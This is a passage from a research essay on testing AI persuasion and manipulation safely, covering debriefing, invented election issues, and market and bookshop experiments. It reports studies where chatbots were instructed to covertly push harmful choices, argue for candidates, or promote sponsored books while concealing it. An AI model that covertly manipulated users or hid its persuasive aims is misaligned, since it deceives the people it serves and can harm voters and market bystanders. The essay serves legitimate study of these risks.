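In the debriefing, Lin and colleagues told US participants that the chatbot had been instructed to change their preference and their interest in voting, and that its messages were not impartial advice. They also described the limitations of AI models, called voting a crucial right and responsibility, and referred participants to official election websites and fact-checkers.

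It is unclear whether participants received this debriefing straight after the conversation or only after the follow-up survey. If they received it straight after the conversation, about a third of the effect remained despite it. If they received it later, the follow-up measured persuasion without a debriefing, and some people learned the truth as late as three days before the election. Either way, the study cannot show how much the debriefing changed the effect, because every group was debriefed.

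Debriefing probably would not reverse the whole effect. In the Canadian study, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised support for its candidate by 7.2 points with its standard instructions but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts. Much of its influence therefore came from information. A debriefing can correct only the false claims, and participants may reasonably keep an opinion they formed from true ones, even after they learn that the chatbot chose those claims to persuade them.

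False information can also keep influencing people after it is corrected. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' performance, but students given high scores still rated their ability higher than students given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained why such impressions tend to persist, worked much better.

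More recent evidence suggests that debriefing can undo the effect of specific false stories. In *Debriefing works*, Murphy and Greene (2023) showed people fabricated news stories about COVID-19, then debriefed them in detail. A week later, the participants' beliefs were similar to those of people who had never seen the stories. This is probably the easiest kind of persuasion to undo, since researchers know exactly what they made up. A chatbot writes something different for each participant, so someone would have to check every conversation before telling people which claims were false.

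A vague warning is a poor substitute for a specific debriefing. In the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues showed 3,140 people a mix of real and fabricated news stories (*False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, 2019). Almost half reported remembering at least one fabricated event. The researchers then told participants that some of the stories might be fabricated and asked them to pick out the fakes, but many did not reconsider their false memories.

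In an active debriefing, researchers show each false claim again, state that it is false, and ask the participant to confirm this before finishing, so that nobody is left to guess. The compulsory quiz that Akbulut and colleagues used serves a similar purpose. It ensures that people have at least seen the correction, whereas they can click past a page of text. But a correct answer only proves that someone knows what the researchers said, not that their opinion of a candidate has returned to where it was.

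The wording of a debriefing probably matters too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images that had already circulated online, such as one of Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. In the first experiment, a label identifying the image as AI-generated reduced belief in the claim by 0.14 SD, while a label calling it altered, manipulated or fabricated reduced belief by 0.27 SD. The AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. These labels appeared with the image, so a later debriefing may work differently, but the results are a reason to tell participants plainly that a claim was false, not just that an AI produced it.

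Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person only one post, to limit exposure to deceptive content, and debriefed everyone extensively. They also barred participants in the first experiment from the second because of the debriefing. This was sensible because a thorough debriefing may make people more suspicious in later studies.

Researchers could measure what a debriefing achieves by asking their main question again afterward. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 in the control group and 54 after a chatbot conversation, then falls to 51 after the debriefing. The debriefing has apparently removed three of the four points. Some participants may be giving the answer they think the researchers want, so a second check a few weeks later would be more convincing. The effect may also fade on its own, and researchers could test for this by randomly delaying the debriefing for some participants.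 They should do this only on a topic with no real vote, because otherwise the delayed group could go to the polls misinformed.

### Persuading people only towards accurate beliefs

Some researchers avoid much of the problem by testing whether AI can move people from false beliefs to true ones. Any influence that outlasts the study should then leave participants better informed. Linegar and colleagues did this with 5,432 registered US voters between October 24 and November 4, 2024, the day before the election. They used "prebunking", or warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they encounter it in full.

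Participants in the treatment group either read an AI-written article or talked with a chatbot about rumours of voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. The control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims, and rated how believable they were. One described allegations that non-citizens could decide the result in Arizona. The prebunking reduced belief in the rumours immediately, and the effect persisted among the 4,385 people who answered again between November 11 and 15.

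The treatment pushed people only towards the truth, but the experiment as a whole did not, because the control group read the same rumours without the refutation just before a real election. The researchers never told participants that the claims were true, and the articles were already in circulation, which limits the harm. Material about voting plans may also have encouraged some of the control group to vote.

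Accurate information can still help one side. If supporters of one party are more likely to believe a rumour, correcting it may change how many of them vote, or whom they vote for. Researchers could reduce this risk by correcting false claims that appeal to different parties, but the effects would cancel out only if they were equal. Slough's limit on the number of participants therefore applies to accurate persuasion as well.

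Telling a chatbot to be accurate also doesn't ensure that both arms get equally accurate information. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to rely on facts, and most of the claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two arms of equal size can therefore expose people to unequal amounts of misinformation. Fixed articles are easier to control because researchers can check them before anyone reads them. Linegar and colleagues found that articles reduced belief in rumours about as well as chatbots did, but only 10% of participants were assigned to an article, so the study could have missed a small difference.

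The main limitation is that a chatbot restricted to the truth can't show how well it would persuade people with lies. Lin and colleagues found no link between how accurate a conversation was and how much it persuaded, which is some reason to think that tests with accurate claims are also informative about dishonest chatbots. But they did not randomise accuracy, so the less accurate conversations may have differed in other ways. Their chatbots also made false claims by mistake, while a chatbot designed to deceive could choose the lie most likely to work on the person it was talking to.

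## What do tests on fictional or little-known issues measure?

Testing a chatbot that lies is safer for outsiders when no real vote depends on what participants believe. Researchers can replace a live contest with something invented, such as a candidate or an investment fund, or with a real issue that few people have heard of. They can also use well-known issues that are not on any ballot, or ask people to make a hypothetical personal decision. However, people rarely have firm opinions about a politician who doesn't exist or a law they have never heard of, so they may be unusually easy to persuade on those topics.

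### Invented candidates and products

An invented election needs enough detail for people to form a preference. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes one for mayor of Storhampton, a made-up small town. The candidates, Bill and Bradley, have slightly conservative and slightly progressive policies, and voters can read neutral news or news slanted towards either man. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a more elaborate election, for president of the fictional Republic of Kingston, which has its own politicians, parties, news media and social network. Student teams built social media bots to influence the election in a four-week competition.

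Both projects also use simulated voters, so they can't show how much a chatbot would persuade people. But researchers could use the same material with human voters, and political psychologists have run mock campaigns for decades. In a method that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk developed, participants watch headlines about fictional candidates scroll down a screen, open the ones they want to read, and vote at the end. Researchers could add a chatbot that supports one candidate and compare the votes with those of a control group.

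Bill is fictional, but participants may apply what they heard about him to real politics. If a chatbot argues that Bill's tax cuts would close schools, some participants may become more sceptical of real tax cuts. If it describes him as a typical Republican and then accuses him of corruption, they may think less of real Republicans. Researchers can tell participants in a debriefing that Bill doesn't exist, but participants may still be persuaded by the argument about taxes. Researchers can reduce this carry-over by inventing the parties as well, and by having the candidates disagree about something local, such as where to build a bridge. They could also measure it by asking both groups about real parties and taxes a week later.

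Akbulut and colleagues invented financial and health products rather than politicians. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform and divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a riskier one, both made up but modelled on realistic funds. In the health experiments, people chose between two supplements with invented names, ingredients and side effects. One sleep aid worked quickly but could leave the user groggy in the morning, while the other was slower and gentler.

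No real fund was at risk, but the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see a professional adviser about applying their new strategy to their own savings. Those who said yes were willing to let an opinion about an invented fund affect a real decision about their savings.

### Real issues that few people know

Unlike an invented candidate, a real but obscure issue has a factual record that a chatbot can draw on. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for topics that divide American liberals and conservatives but that few people have considered. They chose two that conservatives tend to support, unilateralism in foreign policy and covenant marriage, a stricter marriage licence available in three states. They also chose two that liberals tend to support, zoning for multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900,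 a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants.

The 299 participants were split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, and each discussed one conservative topic and one liberal topic with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The researchers' software added a hidden instruction to every message a participant typed, telling the chatbot to answer as a radical right Republican, a radical left Democrat or a neutral citizen.

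Compared with the neutral version, the conservative version increased Democrats' support for the conservative topics and reduced both parties' support for the liberal ones. The liberal version reduced both parties' support for the conservative topics but did not raise support for the liberal ones, probably because the neutral version had already raised it. When someone knows almost nothing about a law against wildlife trafficking, a plain description may be enough to win their support.

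About 81% of participants' opening messages asked what the topic was. Before the chat, participants could say they didn't know enough to have an opinion, but afterwards they had to agree or disagree. For people who started without an opinion, the study therefore measured how a chatbot helps to form one. That is a real danger because many people ask chatbots about things they don't know, but it differs from changing a voter's mind about a familiar candidate.

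The risk to outsiders was very small, because the 299 people were spread across the United States and averaged fewer than one per House district. Fisher and colleagues also chose relatively neutral topics and debriefed everyone to limit lasting effects. But a topic that is little known nationally can still matter locally. Town councils regularly vote on multifamily zoning, so a larger study concentrated in one town could affect a real dispute.

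For its 2024 study *Measuring model persuasiveness*, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, similarly chose topics on which people may have less established views, 28 in all, because entrenched opinions might have reduced the effects. The topics included rules for space exploration, and 3,832 people took part, according to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024).

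### 707 issues instead of one

Researchers can use familiar issues more safely if they spread participants across many of them, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three studies had 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political positions, none of which was the subject of a referendum at the time.

The researchers took the first ten positions from YouGov polls, choosing ones with moderate public support, which left room for opinions to change, and balancing liberal and conservative positions. To build a larger set, they collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and used GPT-4o to remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals, which left 384. They then listed 15 policy areas. GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each sub-topic,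 which added 360 positions (15 × 6 × 4). After checking all 744 by hand, the researchers kept 697.

In each conversation, a chatbot argued for one position, and this moved opinion by an average of about 9 points out of 100 compared with a control group. A month after the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so the conversations made a lasting change to some people's views on real issues.

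Participants were spread unevenly across the issues; an even split would have put about 109 on each. In the first study, 29,560 people discussed the original ten issues in their first conversation, almost 3,000 per issue including the control group. If everyone in the three studies also had one conversation about the larger set of 697 issues, those issues averaged about 110 participants each.

Using many issues also makes the average more informative. Suppose 10,000 people take part, half of them talk with a persuasive chatbot, and their ratings have an SD of 25 points. The standard error of the average effect is 25 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.5 points, whether the participants discuss one issue or 100. But some issues are easier to argue than others. If the true effects vary between issues with an SD of 4 points, the two designs compare as follows:

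| | One issue | 100 issues |
|---|---|---|
| People persuaded on each issue | 5,000 | 50 |
| Error from sampling people | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Error from the choice of issues | 4 points | 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 points |
| Combined error for issues in general | √(0.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.0 points | √(0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.6 points |

However, researchers learn little about any single issue. With 50 people in each group, the standard error for one issue is 5 points.

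Spreading participants across issues limits the pressure on any one policy debate, but not the number of participants who vote in the same place. An even geographic spread would have put about 118 participants in each of the United Kingdom's 650 constituencies. The studies ran from December 4, 2024, to May 12, 2025, and on May 1, Reform UK won a by-election in Runcorn and Helsby by six votes. The studies are unlikely to have decided the result, since the chatbots argued for both liberal and conservative positions, but researchers still need to count participants by district.

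Other studies concentrate on a few major policies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with 5,267 people, about 1,750 per issue, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued for immigration and against a $15 federal minimum wage. This approach exposes more people to persuasion on each issue, but it lets researchers compare chatbots with existing campaign advertisements, which invented policies don't have. The 2025 experiment found no consistent evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

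### Hypothetical personal decisions

Manipulation can also affect what people buy or how they treat a friend. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems of this kind. In one, a user wanted a fitness tracker within a set budget. One of the four options met the user's needs. The others resembled a scam, cost too much or required a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. The researchers left out brand names so that participants would have no favourite. In the emotional scenarios, such as one where a user had fallen out with a close friend, the options were ways of coping, including dealing with the problem constructively and blaming oneself.

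Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The first version tried to help, the second secretly promoted a harmful option, and the third did the same with a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

Participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28.3% and 35.8%. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative versions and 12.8% for the helpful one. Adding the list of tactics did not detectably change these rates.

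These effects are large, but the participants had nothing to lose and knew only what they read in a short description, whereas real shoppers may know a brand, read reviews or ask a friend. Even after talking with the helpful version, participants switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of financial decisions, so many of them probably didn't hold their first choice firmly.

Participants had no real product to buy, so the contamination risk came from what they learned. Someone persuaded that self-blame is a good response to criticism might start blaming themselves when criticized at work. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, and explained the best option in every scenario as soon as the study ended.

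### Why unsettled opinions move further

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind. A simplified version of this idea treats an opinion as the average of everything relevant that a person remembers. If someone's opinion is m, based on n considerations, and a chatbot adds k arguments that each count as v, then:

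Change in opinion = k ÷ (n + k) × (v − m)

Suppose people rate a policy by averaging the scores, out of 100, that they give to each consideration they know about. Two people both rate it at 50, and a chatbot gives each of them five new arguments that they score at 100. The first person's rating was based on five considerations, so it rises by 5/10 × 50 = 25 points. The second person's was based on 95, so it rises by 5/100 × 50 = 2.5 points. The same conversation has ten times the effect on the person who knew less.

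Novelty may add to this, since unfamiliar arguments are more likely to change opinions, as *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) notes. The theory also fits the results of Lin and colleagues, who found effects of about 3 points on presidential preference and 10 to 23 points on a ballot measure, although they used different scales for the two.

Comparisons between people give the theory less support. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who followed a wide range of news were persuaded about as much as those who didn't. Velez and colleagues found that an openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income may have had less effect on people with stronger initial views, but that result depended on how they analysed the data. Someone can follow the news closely and still know little about a particular policy, so neither result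 rules out a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar issues.

Disagreeing with a position is also different from having a settled opinion about it. In the 707-issue study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, who had more room to move toward it.

The theory therefore gives good reason to expect weaker effects for well-known candidates, but it doesn't predict how much weaker. Researchers can't divide a result for Bill of Storhampton by a standard factor to estimate votes for a real mayor. As with a foreign election, the result is a better guide to which of two chatbots is more persuasive than to the size of the effect. Even that ranking could change if one chatbot is better at explaining a new subject and the other is better at answering objections people already have.

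### Do invented issues leave out identity and emotion?

Tests on invented issues could also understate the danger, because manipulation often exploits loyalties and fears that people already have. Participants have no existing loyalty to a party in the fictional Republic of Kingston.

Some evidence supports this worry. Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations about real policies and found that participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the model had disparaged other groups of people. This is only a correlation, and participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model had appealed to fear or guilt. But disparaging a group probably works best if the listener already distrusts that group, so a test with invented groups could miss much of the effect.

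Other results from the same study point the other way. The researchers compared a model told to use manipulative tactics with one that had only a covert goal:

| Topic | What participants discussed | Overall effect compared with reading cards | Did instructions to manipulate add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Invented funds | Strongest | Yes, more people strengthened an existing belief |
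| Public policy | Real policies | Intermediate | No significant difference |
| Health | Invented supplements | Weakest | Yes, more people changed sides |

The instructions made a detectable difference only for the invented products, not for real policies, which suggests that invented topics don't always blunt manipulation. Invention alone can't explain the overall effects either, since the invented topics produced both the strongest and the weakest. But the topics are hard to compare because the control group's cards also differed. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which left less for the chatbot to add.

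Mock elections suggest that people can become attached to a politician who doesn't exist. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson found in *The Affective Tipping Point* (2010) that people who learned a little negative information about a candidate they preferred became more supportive. Their support fell only after they learned more of it, and they grew more anxious as they approached that point. The loyalty and emotion that an invented campaign produces are probably weaker than those built over a lifetime of voting for one party.

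A test can also combine an imaginary decision with real party loyalties. In a second task, Fisher and colleagues asked participants to imagine being mayor of their city and divide spare money between public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. The parties differ on these familiar subjects, yet participants moved toward the other party's priorities. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for schools by 5.0.

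Party loyalty clearly didn't make these people immune to influence. But no real school would lose money if they took bad advice, and the researchers note that fictional or impersonal tasks may make people easier to influence. The realism also brings back some contamination, because a participant who has cut the police budget of an imaginary version of their own city may think differently about the real one.

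Invented issues may also make a chatbot less persuasive by giving it fewer facts to use. Of the eight strategies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. A model can recall many facts about immigration, but it has only the researchers' notes on Bill, so it must repeat them or make things up. This may have happened with the supplements, where participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable than on finance or policy. Longer notes would help, and would let researchers check which claims the model had invented.

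### A comparison that could settle the question

Researchers could find out whether tests on invented issues overstate or understate persuasion by randomly assigning people from one sample to a real or an invented version of the same issue. Some would discuss a proposed congestion charge in a real city, and others a charge with the same costs and benefits in an invented city. The chatbot's instructions, the length of the conversation, the questions and the control condition would have to be the same for both versions.

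The researchers could also tell half the people in each version which political side supports the charge. If opinions move less on the real charge even among people who weren't told, familiarity is the likely reason. If this information makes a manipulative chatbot more effective, tests without political labels probably miss part of the danger.

Such a study would need many people because it compares the chatbot's effect in the real version with its effect in the invented one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two effects, it would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups (chatbot or control, real or invented), or about 12,500 in total. Testing the political label as well would take more people. But only a quarter of the 12,500 would hear a chatbot argue about a real issue, and researchers could spread those people over many issues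 and both sides of each.

None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Akbulut and colleagues come closest. They used one model and similar procedures for real policies and invented products, but this changed the subject as well as whether it was real. Even among real issues, Velez and colleagues say that few studies directly compare universal basic income with other policies. They cite a 2023 experiment in which several kinds of message changed opinions on basic income, while views on an immigration policy clearly shifted only when researchers tailored the messages to the recipient.

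Researchers could start more cheaply with the 707-issue study, whose materials have been published. They could ask a new sample of people how familiar each issue is and how strongly they feel about it, then check whether the study's chatbots had less effect on the familiar issues. This could show how quickly persuasion weakens as people know more, without a chatbot having to persuade anyone else, though it would not cover invented issues.

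## How can market manipulation be tested without moving prices or losing people money?

If a chatbot persuades someone to buy an investment, the purchase can change the price for everyone else within seconds. Economists have deliberately moved prices in live markets to see how other traders respond, and their results suggest that small stakes and cancelled trades protect outsiders less than one might expect. To test AI, researchers can instead build a market or shop that only participants can use.

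### How one purchase reaches other people

Many exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to trade. Anyone who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offers first. Suppose the order book for a small company looks like this:

| Offers to sell | Offers to buy |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $9.90 |
| 100 shares at $10.10 | 100 shares at $9.80 |
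| 200 shares at $10.50 | 200 shares at $9.50 |

In a hypothetical study, a chatbot falsely tells a participant that a company is about to win a large contract, and the participant buys 250 of its shares. The order takes all 100 shares offered at $10.00, all 100 at $10.10, and 50 at $10.50. An outsider who then buys 100 shares pays $1,050 instead of the $1,000 they would have cost before the order. The extra $50 goes to whoever sold the shares, so some outsiders gain and others lose, but none agreed to take part.

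The size of the effect depends on how many shares are for sale near the current price. If 10,000 were on offer at $10.00, the same purchase would leave the price unchanged. In a thin market, where few people have placed orders, a handful of persuaded participants can move the price.

Debriefing corrects the participant's false belief but can move the price a second time. If the participant learns the truth and sells all 250 shares at once, the sale uses up the offers to buy at $9.90 and $9.80 and brings in $2,445, a loss of $90. An outsider who then sells 100 shares gets $950 instead of $990, so each of the two price moves has cost a different outsider money.

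New orders may soon restore the price, but a false impression can last longer. Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) describes an example from a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out only if a certain event happens. A price of 54 out of 100 suggests a 54% chance. On October 15, 2004, one trader on the website TradeSports sold so many shares in George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. It recovered in less than an hour, but the *Wall Street Journal* covered the episode a week later. The trader had invested about $20,000, a tenth of the cost of a full-page advertisement there.

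### Bets that a researcher can take back

A racetrack pools bettors' money, takes a cut and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. A large bet on one horse therefore shortens its odds and reduces what its other backers would win. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) made bets of $500 and $1,000, then cancelled them, and compared each horse he had backed with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly changed the odds and drew slightly more money towards the horse, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero and could have been due to chance.

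The cancellations came about 12 minutes after the bets, and the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf note that this happened long before the race started, when most people had yet to bet. That timing probably protected outsiders as much as the cancellations did.

A later accident shows what can happen without it. In 2012, a customer meant to bet $1,000 on a race at the Emerald Downs track but entered $100,000 (Hegarty, 2012, *Emerald Downs*). This made the odds on the other horses very attractive, and automated betting programs bet heavily on them. The customer cancelled seconds before the start, too late for the programs to withdraw their bets. The pool had grown from about $14,000 to $84,000, and the odds on every other horse had worsened, including for people unconnected to the programs.

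Camerer's bets were far smaller, but automated traders can now react to a temporary bet before a researcher cancels it. Regulators may also look into canceled bets, as California's racing board did in 2013 after customers withdrew several large bets minutes before races, according to *Hollywood Park* (Andersen, 2013).

### Trades in live markets

Rhode and Strumpf conducted their own experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a University of Iowa prediction market, during the 2000 presidential campaign. They made 11 planned trades, choosing the candidate by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index so that the trades contained no information about the election. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets.

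Two arrangements limited the harm. The exchange capped each person's investment at $500, and the researchers gave an outside board their written plan before the first trade. But they also traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, so that a distorted price would be more likely to last until morning. Fewer people were likely to trade at that price overnight, but anyone who did was less likely to find it already corrected.

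The price moved by an average of 4% in the direction of the trades. Half of this change disappeared within two hours and all of it within 12, although the effects of some groups of trades lasted about a day. Iowa ran two linked markets on the same election, one on who would get the most votes and one on each candidate's share. When the researchers traded in only one, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders had not changed their minds about the candidates.

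A much larger experiment found longer-lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events in a currency called Mana. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5, or no bet. The gap between the raised and lowered markets therefore started at 10 points, and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

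These bets were very cheap. Manifold sets prices with a formula based on its reserves of "yes" and "no" shares. In the simplest case:

Price of a yes share = no shares ÷ (yes shares + no shares)

With reserves of 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price is 50%. When someone spends money on yes shares, the formula adds that amount to both reserves, and the buyer receives yes shares from the reserve until the product of the two reserves is 1,000,000 again. Spending about 106 Mana leaves 1,106 no shares and 904 yes shares, and the price becomes 1,106 ÷ 2,010, or 55%. If the reserves were ten times as large, the same price change would cost ten times as much.

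Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point change would have cost more than 200 Mana, which was worth $2. This kept the experiment affordable, but it also selected the markets that were easiest to move. Although they excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, prices in the remaining markets still recovered more slowly where there were fewer people to correct them. In a week, the half of the markets with more traders undid 33% of the change, while the other half undid only 17%. Capping what researchers spend is therefore a poor way to limit how long they distort a price.

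The researchers also excluded closely related markets, so that a bet on one market in the study wouldn't affect another. They split their bets evenly between yes and no, which makes the effects cancel on average, as with chatbots that argue for opposing candidates, but doesn't compensate an individual who overpaid. The bets could also affect people who read the markets without trading, since many of the markets gave public forecasts about the US election and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

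In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi bet in 110 Manifold markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 because a series of identical changes might have made traders suspicious. Other people could now lose real money, though the researchers' bets averaged about $16. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to tell whether real money was the reason.

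Even tiny trades can lead other people to trade much more. In *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics*, Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland (2018) programmed bots to make more than 100,000 trades in 217 cryptocurrencies, each costing less than a cent. Other traders were more likely to buy in the 15 minutes after a bot bought. Over six months, the bots prompted about $16,000 of extra buying, roughly 500 times what their trades cost. This total is imprecise because a few very large trades can dominate it. Still, an ethics committee that looked only at the researchers' budget would have expected almost no effect.

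| Live market | What the researchers staked | Immediate effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetracks | Bets of $500 and $1,000, then cancelled | Visible change in odds | About 20 minutes |
| Iowa, two linked election markets | $3,116 in 11 trades | 4% average price change | Up to 12 hours on average |
| 217 cryptocurrencies | Over 100,000 trades of less than a cent | Chance that the latest trade was a purchase rose from 28% to 30% | Undetectable by 30 minutes |
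| 817 Manifold markets in Mana | At most $2 per bet | 5 points up or down | More than half remained after 60 days |
| 110 Manifold markets in dollar-backed currency | $1,729 in total | 4 points up or down | Still visible after six days |

The Manifold results don't necessarily contradict the Iowa ones, because eleven trades are too few to rule out a small lasting effect, and the markets differed in size and in how closely traders watched them. A researcher planning a new study would be safer assuming the longer estimate.

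### Would a live test of AI manipulation be legal?

In all these experiments, the researchers made the trades themselves, so the results show what can happen once someone has bought or sold, but not how easily an AI system could persuade people to trade. No experiment appears to have measured AI manipulation among people trading in a live market.

The existing results may also understate the risk, because the trades came without explanation and other traders had to guess why the price had moved. A manipulative chatbot would supply a reason, such as the invented contract, which people could repeat after the price had recovered. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest testing whether comments can move a prediction market as bets do, but they did not test this.

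The law is another obstacle. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 outlaws manipulating share prices by spreading false information, as Rhode and Strumpf note, so a chatbot that lied to real investors about a real company could plausibly break this law. It is uncertain whether a regulator would treat an academic study differently. In the case of the Montana mailing, the state's campaign law had no exception for research. Researchers would need legal advice specific to the country and the asset, even if an ethics committee had approved the study.

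### Markets that only participants can enter

In a laboratory market, participants trade an invented security with money from the researchers. Suppose ten people trade a share that will pay either $2 or $8 with equal probability, so it is worth $5 on average. A chatbot falsely tells three of them that the $8 payment is almost certain, and their buying raises the price to $6. A fourth participant, who never spoke to the chatbot, buys at $6 and loses $1 on average. This person is in the same position as an outsider in a real market, but has agreed to take part and can be refunded afterwards. This lets the researchers measure harm to bystanders directly, which is very difficult to do ethically in a live market.

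The main drawback of laboratory markets is that they require many people. Everyone in a market affects the same price, so ten traders provide only one independent observation of it. A study with 400 people would have only 40 such markets, perhaps 20 with a deceptive chatbot and 20 with an honest one. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory markets also tend to involve students trading on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn. People may treat a claim about an urn very differently from a rumour about a company they know.

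Warning participants about manipulation can change the result too. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers could use market prices to make decisions. When managers suspected manipulation, they trusted the prices less and made worse decisions, even if nobody had manipulated the prices. Researchers who must warn participants that a chatbot may lie should therefore give the same warning in the markets with an honest chatbot.

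Paper trading avoids the need for a group. Each participant invests imaginary money while a computer replays recorded prices, so the most anyone can lose is a bonus, if the researchers pay one for good performance. It is best to use old prices and hide the company's name, because participants may otherwise remember what happened next or buy the real share with their own savings after the session. Paper trading can show whether a chatbot changes someone's investments, but not how those investments would affect the price, because the prices are already recorded. People may also take risks with imaginary money that they wouldn't take with money they need for rent.

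A market that uses play money can still do harm. At the time of the main Manifold experiment, users could convert Mana into charitable donations, so a trader who lost Mana had less to give away. Users evidently cared about this, because when Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value of Mana to a tenth, the number of donations to one popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. A private play-money market for recruited participants would remove the effect on charities and on public forecasts. The participants could still lose points or a place in the rankings, though these may motivate them less than money would.

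In a simulated market, software agents do all the trading, so no person can lose money. The results depend heavily on how the agents form beliefs. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 traders and found that prices reversed about 40% of a 5-point change, but none of it when the traders adopted the market price as their own belief. Only evidence from people can show which assumption is closer to the truth. It is also unclear whether a language model can stand in for a human trader. But simulation is more realistic for the part of trading that computers already do. Bots make a large share of the trades on Manifold, and most of the reaction to the mistaken bet at Emerald Downs came from programs.

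### AI salespeople in a closed bookshop

The best recent evidence on AI promotion comes from a study of shopping rather than financial markets. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

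| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here means what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

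Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The labels and warning reduced its success by 5.7 points, but this could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit from labels.

Participants risked very little. They had agreed to join studies involving deception, and the researchers paid for the books. After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that talked with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

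Random sponsorship also protected authors and publishers. The chatbots often promoted one book by adding caveats about the others or describing them flatly, which in a real shop would cost the rival sellers money. Here, any title could be sponsored in one conversation and a rival in the next. The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price and encouraged them to buy the books themselves. Only about a third had wanted to keep their book, so even if all of them bought it, there would have been roughly 700 sales spread over thousands of titles.

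The low stakes also limit what the study can show. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those they persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. But most people in every group preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most cannot have cared much about their choice. Someone investing their savings would probably be more careful, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether the effects extend to expensive purchases or financial products.

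### Estimating a price effect without trading

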